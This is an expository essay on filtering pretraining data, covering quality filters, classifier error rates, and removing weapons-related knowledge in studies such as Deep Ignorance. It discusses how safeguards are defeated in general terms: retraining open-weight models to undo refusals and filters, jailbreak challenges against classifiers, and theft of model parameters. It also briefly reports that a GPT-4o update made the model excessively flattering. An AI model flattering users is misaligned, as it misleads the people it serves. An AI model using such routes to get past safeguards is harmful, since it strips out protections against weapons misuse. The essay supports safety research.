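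Small samples also contain a lower share of near-copies than the full crawl. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a DCLM-Baseline built from a moderate pool and 83% of one built from a pool 20 times larger. RefinedWeb showed the same trend at lower rates. Ten passes through the full crawl would therefore train a model on some pages hundreds of times. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this would change their general conclusion, but they did not test it. They also trained only dense transformers on text from before 2023, when the web had far less AI-generated writing.

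Another objection is that a lower loss on general text need not mean better answers to questions. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can improve one while worsening the other. The objection is only moderately strong here, because two of the three test collections are educational text and the trend was the same on each. Results on three easy question sets were noisier but broadly similar. But none of the tests was as demanding as MMLU, where repeated DCLM-Baseline had its largest lead over RefinedWeb. The raw crawl might need even more compute to outperform filtered text on tests like MMLU.

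Below the crossing point, training on the raw crawl gives a worse model for the same compute. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, which is the case for every training run with a public compute estimate. The combined evidence favours loosening the threshold as compute budgets grow, well before abandoning filtering.

Even when the threshold is very low, a quality score can still be useful for deciding how often each page appears. Mohri and colleagues gave every page in a dataset equal weight, so they never compared the raw crawl with a mix that includes the best pages several times and the rest once. Such a mix might beat the raw crawl even at 10³⁰ operations.

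## Can a classifier keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Removing a subject from a crawl is harder than retrieving it, although both tasks involve finding a few pages among very many. DeepSeek's search probably missed a good deal of mathematics, but a model still learned the subject from the pages it found, because they covered the same material. This redundancy makes removal harder, because if ten pages explain how to do something dangerous and the filter finds nine, the model may still learn it from the tenth.

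### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a developer uses a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to filter a billion pages, of which 100,000 are dangerous. The classifier removes 90,000 dangerous pages and leaves 10,000 in the training data. It also discards 1% of the other 999.9 million pages, or about ten million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred discarded pages is dangerous.

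Raising the threshold would let more dangerous pages through. Lowering it until recall reached 99% would still leave 1,000 dangerous pages, and if that raised the false-positive rate to 5%, the filter would discard 50 million harmless pages.

The ten million pages discarded by mistake are only 1% of the crawl, but a classifier that looks for dangerous biology makes most of its mistakes on other biology. If the crawl has 20 million harmless pages on biology and medicine and all the mistakes fall there, the filter discards half of those pages. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, points out that keywords can't separate hazardous from harmless knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures.

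A multi-stage filter can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that fastText scores every page with a threshold low enough to flag 99% of the dangerous pages and 5% of the harmless ones. A slower classifier then reads only the flagged pages. It confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The rates multiply:

recall = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94

false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

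| | One classifier | FastText, then a slower classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pages left in | 10,000 | 5,950 |
| Harmless pages discarded | 10 million | 0.5 million |
| Pages the slower classifier reads | – | 50.1 million |

At the speeds that Yılmaz and colleagues measured, one copy of their BERT model would take 120 days to classify all one billion pages. FastText would take a little over a day, and BERT would then take another six days to classify the pages that fastText flagged.

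The slower classifier may do worse than this in practice, because the harmless pages that fastText flags are the ones that look most dangerous. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them, the filter would discard 5 million harmless pages instead of half a million. A second stage that only rechecks flagged pages also cannot raise recall.

The effect of missed pages depends on how much a model learns from each one. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They filtered out the Spanish stories but deliberately left some in to imitate an imperfect classifier. Even a small share of missed stories undid much of the filter's effect. This is a severe test because a model learns some of the same common words and grammar from every Spanish story, but learns little about one disease from a page about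 another.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that filtering did poorly when only part of the unwanted text was labeled. Both groups propose steering what the model learns about a subject into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can then switch off. This method worked better than filtering when labels were missing.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

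*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | How it judges a document | Computing cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written set of rules | high | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | a small language model learns from labelled examples | much lower | 0.94 |
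| Holdout loss | compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict the document | high | below 0.94 |
| FastText | weighs single words and bigrams | orders of magnitude below the small model | below 0.94 |
| List of names | measures how densely listed names occur | lowest | not measured |

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model without the usual safety training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

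This test probably made fastText look better than it is. Each document answers one question, so a harmful document is likely to be harmful throughout, with little ordinary text to lower its score. FastText still ranked below the two leading classifiers.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned small model. It tried three filters: the small model alone, the small model alongside the list of names, and the small model followed by Sonnet. For each filter, the team trained one language model on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in both.

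The list of names did not consistently improve results. Sonnet scored best on the synthetic documents, but adding it gave the worst result of the three, with the language model's WMDP score rising slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, and that a prompt may define harm less well than labelled examples do.

This explanation is consistent with how multi-stage filters work. If Sonnet often failed to recognise dangerous material on real pages, it would have cleared pages that the small model had flagged correctly. The result also shows that a high F1 score doesn't guarantee an effective filter. Although the harmful test documents came from WMDP's own questions, the F1 scores did not predict which filter would lower a model's WMDP score.

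With the small model alone as the filter, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

remaining share = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, but that lead was under nine points. If the margins are standard errors, the 33% reduction is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction.

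At the chosen threshold, the filter did not significantly lower scores on MMLU, code or prose. This was true even of MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, where the team had expected an overcautious filter to do the most harm. Mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear trend. The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found the kind of material they meant to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but reading flagged pages can't show how many dangerous pages the filter missed.

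### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They targeted the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, which is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that studies and releases open models. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the same main results.

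Their filter starts with 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents that contain at least two of the terms go on to ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the classifier might have learned to recognise academic writing instead of the subject. To prevent this, the team had a language model rewrite many of the examples as lectures, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages.

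A dangerous passage counts as much in a long document as in a short one, because neither stage averages its evidence over the whole text. Two listed terms are enough to trigger the first stage, however long the document is. ModernBERT, the second stage, processes a long document in pieces and flags it if any piece scores above the threshold.

On test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, which Shilov and colleagues cite as an example of the false positives produced by filters that use little compute. Its precision on the web may be even lower. The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. ModernBERT, with a threshold of 0.5, also flagged only about 3.9 million of these, or 0.94% of all documents. If ModernBERT was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the list flagged were harmless.

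The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. 500 billion came from a deduplicated version of DataComp-LM's dataset, so the text had already passed a fastText quality filter. The other 50 billion were for midtraining and included scientific papers and instruction-style text. For some models, the team removed every document flagged by the keyword list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For others, they used ModernBERT to check the flagged documents in one or both stages of training. For these models, they set ModernBERT's threshold at 0.0105, far below 0.5, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

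WMDP's biology questions are also easier to guess than the 25% chance level implies. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions, which left 868. In another version of the test, the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other three.

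| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and ModernBERT | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and ModernBERT | Keywords and ModernBERT | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
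| Keywords and ModernBERT | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter lowered both WMDP scores, and all the filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately. By Anthropic's formula, using ModernBERT only in midtraining removed half of the lead over guessing on the multiple-choice version and 84% on the version with separate ratings. These reductions are larger than Anthropic's 33%, but the comparison is rough because the questions, the models and the share of text removed all differ.

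The differences between the four filters are too small to interpret. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and there is only one model for each filter.

Filtering did little harm to general abilities. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points when the filter used only keywords, and by 0.1 when ModernBERT reviewed the midtraining text. The second filter also gave a higher average across general tests, but almost all of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that the filter improved the model. The most computationally intensive version of the pipeline added 0.83% to the computation used for training, including what was needed to make examples for ModernBERT.

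The filtered models might have scored lower because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on WMDP and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model evidently lacked the knowledge, not just the practice.

### Retraining, and text supplied in the prompt

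Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the subject the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models' WMDP scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. With retraining, a model protected only by circuit breaking soon scored as well as the unfiltered one. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles wore off its protection, though the same training had no effect on the filtered models. The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the earlier methods.

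In a blog post about the project, also called *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI uses the word "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard that text is to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it could be a serious obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

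Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous text in its prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered model scored little better than chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, it scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool might fill the gap in the same way, though the team points out that a person could also use the search tool directly.

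Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. A filtered model with circuit breaking also resisted several other attacks better than a model with either safeguard alone. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

The team also tried to teach the model false biology by mixing synthetic documents full of errors into the midtraining text, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The documents often raised WMDP scores, perhaps because they made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and so better at guessing.

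These were weak models for their size. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Every result comes from factual questions, not tests of practical laboratory skill. The experiment is good evidence that removing documents can remove knowledge, but we can't tell from it how a much stronger model would use whatever the filter missed.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

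Anthropic's filter and the one in *Deep Ignorance* both discard a whole document even if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

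A classifier first labels each token as medical or not. The developer can then mask the medical tokens, so that the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder, so that the model never sees them. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from the medical words.

Labels for single tokens are hard to obtain. Rathi and Radford got theirs from an existing language model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into features with recognisable meanings. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the labels to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text in both directions, because it needs context to distinguish,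 for example, a medical use of "virus" from one in computer security.

Experiments on models with 521 million parameters tested removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of performance on medicine, removing tokens harmed performance on biology less than removing documents did.

They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the filter's effect as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 from filtering documents and more than 7,000 from replacing tokens with a placeholder.

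That larger number needs some interpretation. These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. A factor of 7,000 is therefore like shrinking the model by

√7,000 ≈ 84 times

or from 1.8 billion parameters to about 21 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, so the figure seems to extend the trend beyond the models they measured. A model that has never learned to predict medical words will also do badly at predicting medical text, whatever it knows about medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure favours masking, and they also tested the largest models on questions. Both document and token filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to about chance. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

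They measured resistance to retraining by how much medical text a model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The largest document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much as a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining, a masked model needed 3 times as much, and one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much. The advantage of document filtering is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and method of suppression, and this one measured how well models predicted text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well they answered questions.

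In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a smaller benefit from token filtering. In models of up to a billion parameters, a token-filtered model needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much medical text as a document-filtered one, whereas the figures from Rathi and Radford imply a factor of nearly nine. The advantage was greatest in the largest of their models, so model size may explain part of the difference. They also argue that any filter only estimates what a model will learn from the remaining text. When they periodically interrupted normal pretraining to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, it needed 20 times as much text as with filtering alone.

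### How much do labelling errors matter?

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when errors were rare, but mattered less when they were already common.

A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the developer lowers its threshold. It then removes nearly all the unwanted text and much harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. The stricter filters lowered performance on every subject at any given model size, so this approach suits developers who have computing power and text to spare.

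Token classifiers were also less affected by poor training labels than document classifiers. A large token classifier trained on a small one's labels was more accurate than the small one, while a large document classifier trained the same way was less accurate. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, which makes the method more practical for subjects without ready-made features.

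Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern but warn that it could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is too small to test this.

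### What fastText could contribute

None of these teams used fastText to remove dangerous material and then trained a language model on the remaining text. Chen and colleagues measured fastText's accuracy only on synthetic documents, and *Deep Ignorance* filtered with keywords and ModernBERT. The evidence that fastText would work as a removal filter is therefore indirect.

FastText looks most promising as a first stage that takes little compute. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about nine documents for each one that ModernBERT confirmed at a threshold of 0.5, and it still worked well. FastText could do the same job using more information, because it learns how strongly each word or phrase points to the subject and can also count evidence that a page is harmless. It would be a poor choice as the only stage, because it can hardly use context to tell a dangerous page from a textbook.

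Even as a first stage, the classifier's main weakness is dilution, as in the earlier example of a dangerous ten-word passage in a 500-word page. A developer could split such a page into ten 50-word windows, score each one, and flag the page if any score exceeds the threshold. This takes little extra computation because the number of n-grams hardly changes.

The drawback is that every harmless page then has ten chances of a false alarm. If each window has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the share of harmless pages flagged is

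1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or 9.6%. Errors on the same page tend to occur together, so the true share would probably be lower. It is close to the 8.42% of documents that the keyword list flagged, which ModernBERT could review for well under 1% of the cost of training. A developer could therefore afford this many false alarms, provided the second classifier is good at clearing them. The recall of such a filter is unknown, and a dangerous sentence that straddles two windows could still get through unless the windows overlap.

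A direct test would replace the keyword list with fastText and leave the rest of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues have released their code and models, which would help. But each of their training runs took about 15,600 GPU hours, and detecting a difference of one or two points on WMDP would require several runs per filter and probably more test questions.

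## Is removing dangerous knowledge worth what it costs?

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering out knowledge of chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. He acknowledged the main argument for filtering, that a model which knows little about a dangerous subject can't help with it, even if someone steals its parameters or tricks it into ignoring its safety training (a jailbreak).

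But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly related to such weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that more research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He was not sure that the reduction in risk would justify the loss to the life sciences, though he thought filtering could be more worthwhile for subjects with few beneficial uses. He also expected filtering to achieve less as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic preferred to use separate classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

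Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replied in a personal capacity that other researchers needed more evidence before drawing a conclusion. Wei had given no figures, and O'Brien asked how much neighbouring knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for a given reduction in dangerous abilities. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter, whether it had tested its models with textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether narrow filtering fails in general or one particular filter failed.

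How much harmless knowledge a model loses to filtering also depends on what replaces the deleted documents. Suppose that biology makes up 25 billion of 500 billion training tokens and a filter removes 5 billion of them. If the developer fills the gap with random web text, biology's share falls from 5% to about 4%. If the developer instead repeats a quarter of the remaining biology, its share stays at 5%. O'Brien's team filled the gap with extra general biology, and he reports that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. An experiment that skips this step will overstate the damage from filtering. But repeating the remaining biology can't restore facts that appeared only in the deleted documents, such as the details of a vaccine for a listed pathogen.

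Wei's account may also be consistent with Anthropic's 2025 study, even though a filter in that study removed a third of a model's lead over guessing on WMDP. That third was only 2.9 percentage points, which a company worried about weapons could fairly call small.

The breadth of the filter may explain more of the disagreement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that removing an entire scientific or engineering domain can protect a model durably, while removing a niche topic does not. Its example of a niche topic comes from research on models of DNA and proteins, which Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe for a general audience in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Its examples of success include *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models did about as well on MMLU's biology questions as the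 unfiltered one. Broad removal evidently doesn't have to destroy knowledge of college-level biology, at least in a small model. But Anthropic's models assist with research, and no one has published a comparable test at the research level.

### Can a model work out what it never read?

After O'Brien summarised the *Deep Ignorance* results in a web forum post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a commenter objected that a model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from pieces that could survive in general physics, accounts of experiments, news reports and fiction. The commenter added that a user could describe the desired effect without naming a weapon, and argued that combining the pieces takes the same reasoning that makes a model useful, so a developer can't remove only the dangerous ability.

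Casper and colleagues cite studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. They leave open whether a model can gain a dangerous ability this way from pages that pass a realistic filter.

The *Deep Ignorance* results count against the objection, at least for small models. When the filtered models rated each answer to WMDP's questions separately, they did not score well above chance, which suggests that general biology was not enough to work out the answers. But those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they chose answers directly instead of reasoning at length. A current reasoning model might do much better with the same gaps in its knowledge.

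How much a model can infer also depends on the kind of fact. It may be able to derive the reason for a step in a procedure from general chemistry. It can't derive which of several strains happened to grow best in a particular experiment, although it might guess. Suppose that a procedure has ten missing details and that a model guesses each correctly 70% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

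0.7¹⁰ = 0.03

A model that is right 95% of the time would succeed with probability 0.60. Removal could therefore work well against a mediocre model and poorly against a strong one, even if both have read the same text. A user with a laboratory could also test and correct the guesses, which would raise the chance of success with either model.

### Does web search make removal pointless?

More data supports the search argument. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions almost as well as the unfiltered one when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. That experiment tested search under ideal conditions, because the right text was already supplied. A model with a real search tool has to use the right search terms, find the relevant text and pick out the reliable pages. However, a web filter mostly removes pages that were public when the crawler fetched them, and many of those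 will still be online.

Search may also explain why Anthropic and O'Brien's team formed such different impressions. O'Brien's team used WMDP to test only what a model remembers, while Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it gave the model search and research tools for its knowledge-based tests of weapons risk. A filter could remove a great deal from a model's memory and hardly change its score on a test that allows such tools.

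In a trial described in the same system card, models clearly gave people help that they did not get from the web alone. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who instead had the stronger Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Still, the difference in scores counts against a common reply to the search argument, which is that anyone who could use a model to search could also search without it.

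The trial can't show why people with a model had an advantage, because they could also use its research tools. The advantage may have come from what the model remembered or from its skill at finding and combining sources, and filtering would remove only the remembered knowledge. Repeating the trial with a filtered version of the same model would probably tell us more than further multiple-choice tests.

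Filtering is useful as a second barrier because other safeguards against misuse are imperfect. Some critics go so far as to call it redundant, arguing that a developer who can stop a model from misusing search, by training or monitoring, can stop it from misusing its memory in the same way. This would be right if those safeguards never failed. Searching is also easier to detect than recall. A company that runs the search tool can log a query or block a page, while a model that answers from memory leaves no such trail before it replies.

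### Do larger models need wider removal?

Larger models generally learn more from each page, so the few dangerous pages that a filter misses may matter more to them. Suppose that a dangerous fact appears on D pages and that a model needs to see it n times to learn it. To keep the fact out, the filter has to leave fewer than n of those pages, so it needs a recall above

1 − n / D

If the fact appears on 200 pages and a small model needs 50 of them to learn it, a recall of just over 75% is enough to prevent that. If a larger model needs only five, recall has to exceed 97.5%. The developer would probably have to lower the threshold a long way to reach that recall, and would lose many more harmless pages.

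Roland and colleagues found the opposite trend in small models, where filtering became more effective as model size increased. Rathi and Radford found the same in the closest thing to a published scaling study of removal, though their study covers medicine, not weapons. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

A scaling study should also track what happens to neighbouring subjects, and Shilov and colleagues offer a way to do so. They removed biology from Wikipedia text and measured the loss separately on biology, on neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment) and on distant ones (culture, geography and history). Raw losses are hard to compare, because lowering a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less computation than lowering it from 3 to 2. Like Rathi and Radford, they therefore converted each loss into the compute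 an unfiltered model would need to reach it, and they expressed the cost of filtering as a share:

compute penalty = 1 − equivalent compute / compute used

Shilov and colleagues based the conversion on four models of 34 to 254 million parameters, so we can't use it to determine the penalty for a frontier model. But if a company published this number for chemistry and medicine, others could check whether Wei's worry about breadth is justified.

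Money is the main obstacle to studying how filtering scales. O'Brien says that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have wanted to do this but lack the compute, and he hoped they could do so in 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, one of the 15,600-hour runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $31,000. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the computation and cost about $3.1 million. The study would also need an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison, and preferably models of several sizes. Most academic groups could not afford this, but it would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

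### The same knowledge, used well

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how closely the benefit and the danger can be linked. Anthropic paired six biologists, three specialists in plant pathology and three general microbiologists, with experts in using language models. It asked each pair to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. With Mythos 5, each pair finished in 16 hours. Independent experts estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

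Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs, though six pairs are too few to say how often this would happen. The exercise had a beneficial aim, and its results would be welcome in agriculture. But Anthropic also counted them as the strongest single sign that the model might replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. A filter broad enough to prevent that might well have removed the agricultural benefit too.

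Blocking questions after training also hinders scientific work. Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect questions about biology and chemistry, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi calls the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic says that it prioritized catching dangerous requests so that it could launch sooner, and that it would improve precision later. Filtering training data involves the same trade-off between recall and precision.

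Blocking is easier to correct than pretraining filtering. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting the classifiers for a new jailbreak can often take one to ten days. A company can also exempt a vetted biologist from the classifiers. A developer has to train the model further if a pretraining filter removed too much, and may have to start again if it removed too little.

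Classifiers of this kind can be hard to get past, though the evidence comes from earlier versions. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight, after an estimated 33 or more hours of work. The classifiers that Anthropic then deployed were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless questions, so they may be easier to get past. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

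### One model or two

O'Brien proposes making two models, one for general use and one for specialists. The developer would pretrain once, on filtered text, and make two copies of the model after midtraining. More than 99% of people would use the first copy, which would cover biology up to perhaps the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the second copy further on the removed text and other sensitive material, and give access only to registered users such as biologists.

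This would avoid much of the trade-off if, as O'Brien suggests, a fairly small group of scientists gets most of the benefit while the main risk comes from the general public. It would help less if the danger comes from a state or from someone who passes the vetting. It would also burden students, doctors in small clinics and others with registering for specialist knowledge they may need only occasionally.

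The second copy might be harder to make than it sounds. The resistance to retraining that O'Brien's team measured in *Deep Ignorance* would hinder a developer building the specialist model as well as an attacker. But the developer would have far more text to retrain on. If the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list removed were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, 140 times as many as the team used for retraining. It is unknown whether that is enough to catch up fully.

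Anthropic already offers two versions of a model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they have the same parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 is available to the public, and Anthropic is setting up a programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. This approach preserves the full model for research and avoids a second training run, but every copy contains the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the parameters. Under O'Brien's plan, a thief would have to steal the specialist model, which the developer could keep on far fewer machines.

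### Why open weights change the answer

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on most of the alternatives to filtering. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off any external classifier that comes with such a model. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't see what they do with it or recall it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It can't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

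Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a closed model and that monitoring and refusals stop 95 of them. A pretraining filter can then make a difference only for the other five. If the same people download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, the filter can make a difference for all 100. The model loses the same useful biology knowledge in both cases, so filtering may be worthwhile for an open model even if it isn't for a closed one. Closed models are usually more capable, which makes each failure more serious, though Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag only 6 to 12 months behind.

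Wei was writing about Anthropic's closed models, and O'Brien accepts that reasonable people can disagree about those. O'Brien's case is much stronger for open-weight models, where he sees little else to stop an attacker from extracting dangerous knowledge. But Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the attack burdensome. The two-model plan may suit developers of open-weight models best, since they could release the filtered model openly and offer the specialist version only through their own servers.

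### What developers do now

Few developers describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

| Model | Weights | Filtering that the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | open | harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | closed | cleaning and filtering "including deduplication and classification" |
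| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | closed | the same wording |
| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | open | duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content |

OpenAI's description is the most specific about weapons. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Casper and colleagues note that a team at OpenAI (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. But Casper and colleagues also say that comparisons with more successful filters are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much text they removed or how much compute they used for filtering.

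Anthropic's wording could describe a quality filter as well as a weapons filter. It uses the same general wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model it treats as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists classifiers, monitoring, vetting, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, threat intelligence and rapid response among its protections against weapons misuse. It does not list pretraining filters, which fits Wei's account.

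Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to do this research, but that she didn't know whether they do. She said they keep their pretraining methods secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly out of concern over copyright.

Reflection's Beam is the clearest case of an open-weight developer putting off the removal of weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions filters for individual harms only as future work. Beam correctly answered 52% of the text questions on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection trained Beam to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the model's parameters can try to undo this with further training.

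Reflection justifies the release by comparing Beam with what people can already download. Another open model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on the same virology test, so removing this knowledge from Beam alone would have done little to stop a determined user. Every developer of an open-weight model can make the same argument as long as one capable unfiltered model is available. Filtering the next model would matter only if it was more capable than every unfiltered model, or if several developers agreed to filter theirs.

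## Does filtering change how a model behaves as well as what it knows?

Developers remove text about weapons to limit a model's knowledge, and they remove abuse and pornography mainly to change its behavior. A model's knowledge doesn't always predict its behavior. It may be able to explain what a slur means but hardly ever use it, or have little knowledge of poisons but still comply with a request to help poison someone. Researchers test knowledge with questions that have correct answers, and they measure a tendency by giving a model many chances to act in a certain way and counting how often it does.

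### Text about harm and harmful text

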